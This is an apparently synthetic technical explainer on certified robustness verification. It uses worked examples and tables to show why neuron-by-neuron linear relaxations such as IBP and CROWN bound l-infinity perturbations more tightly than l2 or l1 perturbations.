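# Why elementwise linear relaxations favour the l-infinity norm in certified robustness

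## Certified robustness, perturbation norms and linear relaxation

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's prediction. It grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people often see no difference, but which a neural network misclassifies. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) shows a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labels a goldfish after such an alteration. Attack algorithms can search for these alterations, but a failed search does not rule them out, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no change in a given set alters the prediction.

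Many fast methods for producing certificates replace the nonlinear parts of a network with straight lines, one neuron at a time. These methods work with several measures of perturbation size, but they do much better with the l-infinity norm than with the other common norms.

### Balls, margins and certificates

An image with n pixel values is a vector of n numbers, and a perturbation is the difference between the altered vector and the clean one. Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, its l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and its l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The l_p ball of radius ε contains every input whose difference from the clean input has l_p norm at most ε. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), notes that with two pixels the l1, l2 and l-infinity balls are a diamond, a circle and a square. In higher dimensions the square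 becomes a box and the diamond becomes a cross-polytope.

In the box, each coordinate can change by up to ε independently, while in the l2 and l1 balls all coordinates share one limit. With ε = 1, an attacker changing two pixels equally can move each by at most 1 in the box, about 0.71 in the l2 ball and 0.5 in the l1 ball. The norm and radius together define the threat model, which is the set of perturbations the attacker may use.

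A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The exact margin against another class is the minimum, over all inputs in the ball, of the correct class's score minus that class's score. If the margin is positive against every other class, no input in the ball changes the prediction. A verifier is an algorithm that computes a guaranteed lower bound on each exact margin, and positive bounds for all the other classes form a certificate. A sound verifier never certifies an input that is not robust. A negative bound is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the bound may be too loose.

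Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at the stated radius. It therefore depends on both the model and the verifier. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) write certified robustness as a function of the network's parameters, the radius and the certification method. A low figure can result from a fragile model or a weak verifier. A certified defence combines a model with a verifier, and the model has usually been trained so that this particular verifier succeeds. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues found that such models often have low certified accuracy under a verifier they were not trained for.

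### Why exact verification does not scale

The networks in most of this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0), where z is the neuron's input, called its pre-activation. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so if the side were fixed for every neuron, the whole network would be one linear function and the margin would be easy to minimise. With k neurons that can fall on either side, there are up to 2^k such cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace the proof, a reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT, to the paper on Reluplex, an early exact solver. Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can even guarantee a radius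 within a constant fraction of the true one.

Complete verifiers, which always reach a definite answer if they run long enough, have improved greatly. According to Li and colleagues, they can handle around 100,000 neurons in models trained to be certifiable, and about 10,000 neurons across roughly six layers in other models. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes how it works. The verifier constructs a linear lower bound on the function over a box and certifies the box if the bound's minimum is positive. Otherwise, it splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the process. Even this complete verifier therefore relies on a loose bound that is quick to compute, and a looser bound means more splitting.

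An incomplete verifier skips the splitting and runs in polynomial time, but it sometimes fails to certify inputs that are robust. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original CROWN algorithm, which took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. However, according to Li and colleagues, even the tightest method that relaxes neurons one at a time usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

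### Replacing a ReLU with two lines

Suppose a verifier has shown that a neuron's pre-activation z stays within an interval [l, u] over the ball. If u is at most 0, the neuron always outputs 0. If l is at least 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no approximation, because it is already linear over the ball. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, meaning that some inputs in the ball may switch it on and others off.

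For an unstable neuron the verifier uses two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, which keeps it on or below the graph. This relaxation is called elementwise, or neuron-by-neuron, because each neuron's two lines are valid on its own interval regardless of the other neurons' values.

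The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The gap is 0.75 for the interval [−1, 3] and 1.5 for [−2, 6], which is twice as wide. Tighter intervals shrink this gap, and they may also exclude zero, which makes the neuron stable.

The slope α can be chosen freely within its range. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned every α by gradient steps to get the best final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Because any α in the range gives a valid bound, the tuning can stop at any point and the certificate still holds.

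### Backward bound propagation

Bound propagation carries these lines through the layers until they bound the output. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to follow the whole procedure. Let the clean input be (0, 0), let the perturbation set be the l-infinity ball of radius 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1, f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.4.

Here f is the correct class's score minus a rival's; verifiers fold that subtraction into the weights of the last layer.

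The procedure first computes an interval for each pre-activation. In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so its exact range over the ball is easy to compute. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −1 to 3, so both neurons are unstable.

Next comes the backward pass, which starts at the output. ReLU(z₁) enters f with a positive weight, so a lower bound on f needs the lower line, αz₁. ReLU(z₂) enters with a negative weight, so it needs the upper line, 0.75(z₂ + 1). The result is

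f ≥ αz₁ − 0.75z₂ + 1.65.

Substituting the definitions of z₁ and z₂ turns this into a linear function of the input itself:

f ≥ (α − 0.75)x₁ + (α + 0.75)x₂ + α + 0.9.

What remains is to minimise a linear function over the ball. In a box every coordinate simply goes to its worse end, and the minimum is 0.15 − |α − 0.75|. With α = 1, the choice that Zhang and colleagues' rule makes for this interval, the bound is −0.1 and the verifier returns no certificate. With α = 0.75 it is 0.15, and the input is certified. The exact margin is 0.4, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so even the best slope leaves some looseness. (The slope u/(u − l), which equals 0.75 here, is the one that an earlier method, Fast-Lin, used for every unstable neuron. The toy network happens to favour it. On large trained networks Zhang and colleagues' rule certified average radii 19 to 26 per cent larger.)

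In a deeper network, the pre-activations of later layers are no longer linear in the input, so CROWN computes their intervals by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output and running the backward pass from there to the input, layer after layer. This accounts for much of the computation, which grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons.

Cruder intervals can save that work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them inside parts of their networks to spread the computation over two graphics processors, and compared the final bounds with those from ordinary CROWN. The bounds shifted by between 2.5 and 5.6 on networks of size 256×4, and by more than 700 on one of size 256×6. They remained valid, but a shift of that size makes bounds useless for certification.

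### Interval bound propagation

The cruder intervals in that experiment came from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. At a linear layer with weights W, biases b, and input bounds l and u, the new lower bound is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The new upper bound swaps l and u. IBP then applies the ReLU to both bounds.

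In the example above, IBP puts both ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) in [0, 3], so its lower bound on f is 0 − 3 + 2.4 = −0.6. This bound assumes that ReLU(z₁) = 0 and ReLU(z₂) = 3 at the same input, which is impossible because ReLU(z₂) reaches 3 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where ReLU(z₁) is 1. The same kind of error can occur without a ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. CROWN finds this range exactly, while IBP adds the two separate intervals and gets [−4, 4]. CROWN's backward pass adds up the coefficients of each input before it takes any minimum, so the x₂ terms cancel.

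A loose verifier can still produce a good certified defence. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each of several relaxations. IBP was by far the loosest of them on a normally trained network, yet training with it gave 86.8 per cent certified robustness at l-infinity radius 0.3, against 70.2 per cent for training with CROWN. They attribute this to some of the tighter relaxations giving a loss that jumps or is highly sensitive to changes in the weights, which makes it hard to minimise by gradient descent. A comparison of defences therefore reflects both how tight each bound is and how well a network can be trained with it.

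### One algorithm, three norms

The backward pass works for any l_p ball with p ≥ 1, not only the box, because a linear function has a closed-form minimum over every such ball, given by the dual norm l_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Zhang and colleagues defined CROWN in this general form and ran it for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified radius was 1.88 in l1, 0.228 in l2 and 0.00997 in l-infinity, at between 3.5 and 3.8 seconds per image. The improvement over Fast-Lin was 19, 21 and 21 per cent respectively. These figures can hardly show whether the method suits one norm better than another. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable, and Fast-Lin also relaxes neurons one at a time, so comparing it with CROWN would not reveal any weakness the two methods share.

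Later assessments treat the norms far less evenly. Li and colleagues rate each family of verifiers by the norms it supports. Every family based on linear relaxation, from IBP through CROWN's to full linear programming, gets a plain tick for l-infinity but a bracketed one for l2 and l1, which means that the method works but is not as tight as others. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes bound propagation as particularly effective against l-infinity perturbations but says it performs "surprisingly poorly" under l2. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, is also a lead author of the original CROWN paper, so the criticism does not come from a rival group.

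At least as Li and colleagues describe it, IBP favours the l-infinity norm because its first step replaces any input ball with the l-infinity box, the interval from −ε to +ε around every pixel. CROWN uses the original ball instead. In a two-layer network, it does so twice, to compute the hidden neurons' intervals and to minimise the final linear function, and both computations are exact for every p. The only inexact step is replacing each unstable ReLU with its two lines, and the ball affects those lines only through l and u.

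## What it means for a bound to favour one norm

The claim that a verifier favours the l-infinity norm is about how far each of its bounds is from the exact margin. Comparing the bounds with each other at equal radius cannot support this claim, because the l-infinity bound is normally the lowest.

### Equal radii

A perturbation's largest absolute coordinate change is at most its Euclidean length, which is at most the sum of its absolute coordinate changes. So at equal radius, the l-infinity ball contains the l2 ball, which contains the l1 ball. An l-infinity certificate at radius ε therefore also holds for l2 and l1 at ε, whichever verifier produced it.

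The minimum over a larger set can only be lower or equal, so the exact margin is lowest for l-infinity and highest for l1. With well-chosen slopes, CROWN's bounds follow the same order. A verifier can thus return a higher bound for l1 than for l-infinity, but that bound can still be looser if the exact margin rises by more than the bound does.

A small network shows this. Let the two hidden neurons receive the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly, let the clean input be (0, 0), and let the correct class's score minus the rival's be

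g = 1.6 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

In all three balls of radius 1, each coordinate ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper line for each neuron is (z + 1)/2. Both neurons have negative weights in g, so CROWN uses only their upper lines and obtains g ≥ 0.6 − x₁/2 − x₂/2. The minimum of this linear function over each ball is 0.6 minus the dual norm of (1/2, 1/2). That dual norm is 1 for the l-infinity ball, 0.71 for l2 and 0.5 for l1.

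| Ball of radius 1 | Exact margin | CROWN's bound | True fall | Fall allowed for | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | −0.40 | −0.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| l2 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| l1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Both the bound and its looseness increase down the table. For l-infinity, CROWN finds the exact margin and correctly gives no certificate, because the input is not robust. For l2, the input is robust, but CROWN fails to prove it.

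### The looseness ratio

The last column shows the verifier's bound on the worst-case fall in the margin, divided by the true worst-case fall. Both falls are measured from the margin at the clean input, and a ratio of 1 means the bound is exact. This ratio is the most direct measure of whether a bound favours a norm, but it requires the exact worst-case margin, which is available only for networks small enough for complete verification.

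The ratio also depends on the input, the rival class and the radius. The network f from the earlier backward-pass example has two stable neurons for any l-infinity radius up to 0.5, so CROWN is exact at those radii. At radius 1, the ratio is 1.125 with the best slope.

For that network the preference is reversed. At radius 1 its exact margin is 0.4 in all three balls, because the worst point (0, −1) lies in each of them. CROWN's best bound is 0.15 for l-infinity, 0.34 for l2 and 0.4 for l1, which gives ratios of 1.125, 1.03 and 1. The pre-activation intervals shrink from [−1, 3] for l-infinity to about [−0.41, 2.41] for l2 and [0, 2] for l1, where both neurons are stable. The preference for l-infinity is therefore a tendency that depends on the network and the radius, and two-neuron examples can show either preference.

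A large ratio does not always prevent certification. If the margin can fall by at most 0.01 and the verifier's bound on the fall is 0.1, the ratio is 10, but the verifier still certifies an input with a clean margin of 2.

### What attacks can tell about looseness

On larger networks, researchers use an attack in place of the exact margin, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers the margin and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The lowest margin it finds is an upper bound on the exact margin, while the verifier's result is a lower bound. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides.

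One measure built this way is the certified radius divided by the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds. In the network g, setting CROWN's bound to zero gives certified radii of 0.8 for l-infinity, 0.94 for l2 and 1.07 for l1. The true radii are 0.8, 1.13 and 1.6, so a perfect attack would give quotients of 1, 0.83 and 0.67. A real attack may succeed only at a larger radius, which lowers the quotient although the verifier is unchanged. An observed value of 0.4 therefore means that the verifier certifies somewhere between 40 and 100 per cent of the true radius. (The comparison of linear programming with complete verification by Li and colleagues avoids this problem, because complete verification supplies the true radius.)

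A radius quotient also depends only on where the bound reaches zero, not on how quickly it falls before or after that point. Chiu and colleagues plot the whole curve for l2 perturbations, averaging the lower bounds and the PGD margins over 90 cases (nine wrong classes for each of ten images). They argue that the gap between the two matters only at radii where the PGD margin is still positive, since every convex relaxation becomes loose at a large enough radius. Their averages show the trend well, but the radius where an average bound crosses zero is not a certified radius for any particular image.

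Most papers compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. If a verifier certifies 40 per cent of inputs and 70 per cent survive the attack, anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent of inputs may be robust but uncertified. Sometimes the gap is small. On one small MNIST network, Chiu and colleagues' slowest verifier certified 53 per cent of the test images at an l2 radius of 1, and 54 per cent survived PGD, so if a faster verifier certifies fewer images on that network, nearly all of the shortfall is due to its looseness.

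Even a narrow bracket measures looseness only indirectly, because accuracy depends solely on the signs of the bounds. A slightly loose verifier may fail to certify most images if their margins are just above zero, while a very loose one may still certify them all if the margins are large. Once certified accuracy reaches zero, further loosening cannot change it.

Differences in attack quality also make it harder to compare norms. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, describe AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, as reliable for l2 and l-infinity, and note that its later extension to l1 outperformed all existing l1 attacks. Results from the older l1 attacks would have overstated accuracy under attack and made l1 verifiers look looser than they were.

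### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm always implies a certificate in another, but often at a much smaller radius. If each of n coordinates changes by ε, the perturbation has l-infinity norm ε, l2 norm √n·ε and l1 norm n·ε. The smallest l2 ball that contains the l-infinity ball of radius ε therefore has radius √n·ε, and the smallest such l1 ball has radius n·ε.

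CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. The smallest l2 ball that contains an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 (eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale) has radius about 1.74, and the smallest such l1 ball has radius 96.4. The table gives the largest radius that a CIFAR-10 certificate in one norm guarantees in each of the others.

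| Certificate | Implied l-infinity radius | Implied l2 radius | Implied l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2, 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Croce and Hein give 8/255, 0.5 and 12 as the usual radii for l-infinity, l2 and l1 on this dataset. None of these three balls contains another, so a certificate for one guarantees little for the other two. In an earlier paper, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019), they attacked normally trained models inside an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball, chosen so that neither contained the other. No adversarial example found in one ball lay in the other.

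Combining an l1 certificate with an l-infinity certificate can do little to improve the l2 guarantee. Croce and Hein calculate that robustness in the l1 ball of radius 12 guarantees an l2 radius of 0.217, and that adding robustness in the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 raises this only to 0.219. For a linear classifier, the two together guarantee a radius of roughly 0.6, because the inputs on one side of its boundary form a half-space, and a half-space that contains both balls also contains every line segment between them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the larger radius is guaranteed only if the linear piece around the input extends far enough.

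The true radii also differ between norms by an amount that depends on the model. For a linear classifier, the l_p distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The true l2 radius is therefore √n times the l-infinity radius if all n weights have the same size, and equal to it if only one weight is nonzero. In the original CROWN paper, the average l1 radius on MNIST was 8.2 times the l2 radius, which was 23 times the l-infinity radius. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for any classifier both ratios of true radii lie between 1 and 28. An exact verifier could have produced the same pattern, so these averages don't show that CROWN favours any norm.

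Other kinds of verifier favour l2. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by sampling its predictions under random noise, gives strong l2 certificates when the noise is Gaussian. According to Li and colleagues, the best way to get an l-infinity certificate from this method is to divide the l2 radius by √n, which makes the l-infinity radius very small for large images.

Another family of methods bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most that its outputs can change per unit of change in the input. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the certified radius as c/L times the gap between the two highest scores, where c is 1 for l1, 0.71 for l2 and 0.5 for l-infinity. These constants are close together, but the usual network designs can severely limit certification in l-infinity. The paper constructs datasets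 of n-digit binary strings, labelled by simple rules such as logical AND. Some classifier can certify an l-infinity radius of 1/2 on these datasets, but no network built from the usual norm-bounded linear layers and elementwise activations can certify more than 1/(2n). This is a worst case over specially built datasets, and it limits the whole certified defence, the network as well as the verifier. Still, it shows that l-infinity is not simply the easier norm to certify.

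### How much of the box each ball fills

The l2 and l1 balls of radius ε lie inside the l-infinity box of the same radius and touch all its faces. In two dimensions, the l2 ball fills about 0.785 of the box and the l1 ball fills half. In ten dimensions, they fill about 0.0025 and 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ of it. In n dimensions, the l2 share is π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ Γ(n/2 + 1)), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and the l1 share is 1/n!. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, the l2 share is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰.

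When a verifier replaces a ball with its box, the loss in the margin depends on how far the box extends in the worst direction, not on these volume figures, because a margin is a minimum over the set. Over a ball of radius ε, a linear function with weights w can fall below its value at the centre by up to ε times the dual norm of w. Replacing the l2 ball with the box therefore multiplies the maximum fall by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √n and equals 1 when only one weight is nonzero. In ten dimensions, the box has about 400 times the volume of the l2 ball, but the maximum fall grows by a factor of at most 3.2. Replacing the l1 ball with the box increases the volume 3.6 million times and the maximum fall at most tenfold.

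Volume is also far too sensitive to the radius. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 but only doubles how far a linear function can fall from its value at the centre. The distance to the corners is more informative. Chiu and colleagues point out that a corner of the box is √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the l2 ball, so replacing the ball with the box can increase the attack radius by that factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 55.

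### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

The balls described so far include impossible images, with pixels darker than black or brighter than white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the realistic perturbation set is the part of the ball inside the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Containment at equal radius still holds, because the same cube cuts all three balls.

Clipping the l-infinity ball to the valid pixel range [0, 1] leaves a box, because each pixel still varies independently. For example, a pixel at 0.9 with ε = 0.3 ranges over [0.6, 1] instead of [0.6, 1.2]. Bound propagation can use these shorter intervals without extra computation. On MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white, clipping removes nearly half of many intervals.

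Once l2 and l1 balls are cut to the valid pixel range, they are no longer balls, and the dual norm no longer gives the exact minimum of a linear function. That minimum is still easy to compute. For l1, it is found by changing the pixel with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then the pixel with the next largest weight, and so on until the budget is used up. A verifier that keeps the whole ball remains sound, but it also covers images with invalid pixel values. With an l1 radius of 12, the uncut ball lets one pixel change by 12, whereas a real attacker must spread that change over at least 12 pixel values. If one weight dominates, the uncut ball can overstate how far a linear function falls by a factor of 12 or more. When an attack respects the pixel limits and the verifier ignores them, this mismatch accounts for part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack,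 and a tighter relaxation of the ReLUs would not remove that part.

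## How neuron-by-neuron bounds lose tightness for l1 and l2 perturbations

Bounds for l2 and l1 perturbations are loose because the verifier sets the lines that bound each ReLU from that neuron's interval alone. Some verifiers add to the looseness by using a crude method to pass intervals from one layer to the next. Minimising a linear function of the input does not add to it, because bound propagation does this step exactly for every l_p norm.

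### Minimising a linear function over a ball

Let x₀ be the clean input, and let w·x + h be a linear function with weights w and a constant h, called the offset. Its minimum over the l_p ball of radius ε around x₀ is

w·x₀ + h − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The first two terms are the function's value at the clean input, and the last is the largest fall that a perturbation δ can cause. Hölder's inequality limits |w·δ| to ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, so the fall is at most ε‖w‖_q, and some perturbation in each ball reaches this limit. In the box, the attacker moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so the fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the l2 ball, the attacker moves opposite to w, and the fall is ε times the Euclidean length of w. In the l1 ball, a best attack moves only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by ε against that weight's sign. With w = (3,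 −4) and ε = 1, these three attacks are (−1, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the function falls by 7, 5 and 4.

The formula is an equality, so applying it does not loosen the bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural feedback systems, describes these relaxations as exact at linear layers and inexact at nonlinearities. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, note that linear bound propagation also adds no error in the perturbation set itself if the set is convex, as every l_p ball with p ≥ 1 is.

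Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen study an attacker who may change at most t pixels by any amount within the valid range. The set of images this attacker can produce is not convex, but a linear function can still be minimised exactly over it by making the t most damaging single-pixel changes. If t = 3 and those changes lower the function by 5, 1 and 1, the total fall is 7. They also tried a polytope shaped like an l1 ball around the set. Volume is again a poor guide to how loose a bound will be, because in high dimensions the polytope has almost the same volume as the set's convex hull, but it allows a fall of t times the largest single-pixel fall, which is 15 in this example.

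### From exact intervals to a box

For a first-layer pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the formula gives the exact range over the ball:

wᵢ·x₀ + bᵢ ± ε‖wᵢ‖_q.

CROWN computes its first-layer intervals this way. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of IBP that does the same, so its first step no longer replaces the input ball with a box. A verifier can therefore compute exactly how far each first-layer neuron can move for any p.

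The intervals do not record how far the neurons can move together. Suppose the first layer passes two coordinates on unchanged, and the perturbation set is the unit l2 ball around 0. Each pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], and the two intervals together describe a square. The point (1, 1) is a corner of that square, but no attacker can reach it, because moving one coordinate to 1 uses up the whole budget. This coupling between the neurons is lost once the verifier describes them by separate intervals. For the l-infinity ball there is no coupling to lose in this layer, since the set of reachable pre-activations is the square itself. (A layer that mixes coordinates can create coupling under l-infinity too.)

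Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call the resulting looseness geometric loss. They measure the enlargement for pre-activation sets that are axis-aligned ellipsoids. If d lists an ellipsoid's half-widths, the corners of its enclosing box are ‖d‖₂/‖d‖_∞ times as far from the centre as the ellipsoid's farthest point. This factor is √n when all n half-widths are equal, but only 1.01 when they are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, because the box is nearly as thin as the ellipsoid.

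### ReLU lines that must hold at every corner

The verifier next replaces the ReLUs with lines. Each neuron's lines are valid throughout its interval, so the resulting linear bound is valid throughout the box, including the corners the attacker cannot reach.

In their 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues show that for any weights on the ReLUs, some choice of slopes α makes the linear bound's minimum over the box equal to the true minimum. The neurons vary independently over the box, so the minimum of their weighted sum is the sum of the separate minima. If a neuron's weight is negative, its term is smallest at the upper end of its interval, where the upper line touches the ReLU. If the weight is positive, the term is smallest where the ReLU is 0, and the lower line with α = 0 has the same value there.

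The upper line touches the ReLU only at the two ends of the interval. In an l-infinity box, the attacker can push every neuron to an end at once. An l2 attacker who spreads the budget over many coordinates leaves each one partway along its interval, where the line lies above the ReLU. An l1 attacker who uses the whole budget on one coordinate moves that neuron to the end of its interval and leaves the others at their clean values. In both cases the verifier allows combinations of activations that the neurons cannot produce.

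Zhu and colleagues give a useful way to see this in the formula for Fast-Lin. They treat each unstable ReLU as a linear function with Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), plus an extra perturbation of between 0 and −ul/(u − l) chosen by an imaginary adversary. The network is then linear, and the certified bound has three parts:

- the margin of this linear network at the clean input;
- minus ε‖w‖_q, where w holds the linear network's overall weights on the input;
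- minus the sum, over all unstable neurons with a negative effect on the margin, of the largest extra perturbation times the size of that effect.

The input perturbation's contribution to the bound shrinks with the dual norm as p falls. The relaxation errors at individual neurons have no joint limit, so each one takes its worst-case value regardless of the others. For given intervals and slopes, their total is the same whether the input region is an l-infinity box, an l2 ball or an l1 cross-polytope.

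A small classifier from the same paper shows the effect. Its margin is x₂ − |x₁|, which the network computes with four ReLUs, writing |x₁| as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) and x₂ as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Zhu and colleagues proved that Fast-Lin is exact for l-infinity over a whole region of inputs, although some of the neurons are unstable. One of those inputs is (0.1, 0.42), with radius 0.2. In all three balls of this radius, x₁ ranges over [−0.1, 0.3] and x₂ stays positive, so only the two neurons that compute |x₁| are unstable. Their upper lines add up to 0.5x₁ + 0.15, and the bound on the margin is x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.15. The dual norm extends the calculation to l2 and l1:

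| Ball of radius 0.2 | Exact margin | CROWN's bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | −0.080 | −0.080 | 1.00 |
| l2 | 0.037 | −0.004 | 1.14 |
| l1 | 0.120 | 0.020 | 1.50 |

The worst point in the box is (0.3, 0.22), where x₁ is at the end of its interval and the lines add up to exactly |x₁|. The worst point in the l2 ball is about (0.24, 0.28), where the lines add up to 0.27 but |x₁| is 0.24. The input is robust to l2 perturbations of this size, but CROWN narrowly fails to prove it.

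### The loss in a sum of n ReLUs

A sum of ReLUs shows how the loss grows with dimension. Let

s(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − … − ReLU(xₙ),

and take the unit ball around 0. Chiu and colleagues use this function with n = 2 in the SDP-CROWN paper to compare linear bounds on the l2 ball.

In every unit l_p ball, each coordinate ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + 1)/2. Substituting these lines gives

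s(x) ≥ −n/2 − (x₁ + … + xₙ)/2.

The weights on the input are all −1/2. Their dual norm is half of n^(1/q), which equals half of n^(1−1/p). The certified bound is therefore

−½(n + n^(1−1/p)).

Negative coordinates contribute nothing to s, so the attacker keeps every coordinate at or above 0. Then s is minus the sum of the coordinates, and its exact minimum is −n^(1−1/p).

For n = 2, s is the earlier two-neuron network g without its constant 1.6. CROWN's bounds are −2 for l-infinity, −1.71 for l2 and −1.5 for l1, against exact minima of −2, −1.41 and −1. The function is 0 at the clean input, so the looseness ratio is the certified bound divided by the exact minimum:

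½(1 + n^(1/p)).

The formula for general p comes from the calculation above, while Chiu and colleagues analyse the l2 case. For l-infinity, the ratio is 1 in every dimension because 1/p is 0. The ratio grows with the square root of n for l2 and in proportion to n for l1.

| Unit ball, n = 100 | Offset | Largest fall of the linear part | CROWN's bound | Exact minimum | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
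| l-infinity | −50 | 50 | −100 | −100 | 1 |
| l2 | −50 | 5 | −55 | −10 | 5.5 |
| l1 | −50 | 0.5 | −50.5 | −1 | 50.5 |

In each row, the linear part falls by half the true amount, so it scales correctly with the norm. The offset stays at −50 because it comes from the 100 upper lines, which depend only on the interval [−1, 1]. At the l2 attacker's best point, every coordinate is 0.1, so each ReLU outputs 0.1 but its upper line gives 0.55. These 100 gaps of 0.45 make the bound too low by 45.

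For 3,072 coordinates, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio would be about 28 for l2 and 1,537 for l1. The bounds loosen gradually as p falls from infinity. With n = 100, the ratio is still only 1.29 at p = 10. The ratio also depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If the ReLUs carry weights −c₁ to −cₙ, with all cᵢ > 0, it becomes ½(1 + ‖c‖₁/‖c‖_q), which is close to 1 if one weight dominates.

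Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN cannot tighten this bound, because all the ReLUs in s have negative weights, so only their upper lines enter the bound, and those lines have no free slope to adjust. A solver that keeps the true input ball and minimises over all activations allowed by each neuron's upper and lower limits also gets −55 for l2, because the upper lines still allow every activation to rise to (xᵢ + 1)/2. The looseness therefore comes from the relaxation and remains whichever algorithm solves it.

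In a deeper network, the loose bound also widens the intervals of later neurons. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives z = 20 + s(x), again with n = 100. Over the l2 ball its true range is [10, 20], so it is stable. CROWN's interval is [−35, 20], so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and draws an upper line up to 12.7 above a ReLU that needed no approximation. Over the l-infinity ball the neuron is unstable, with the range [−80, 20], and CROWN computes that range exactly.

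### The enclosing-box explanation

In the SDP-CROWN paper, Chiu and colleagues explain the same weakness in terms of the input ball. They consider all the linear functions that stay below the margin throughout the ball. The best of these would give the exact minimum margin over the ball, since the constant function equal to that minimum is one of them, but searching all of them is intractable. Bound propagation searches only among those that stay below the margin throughout the smallest box containing the ball.

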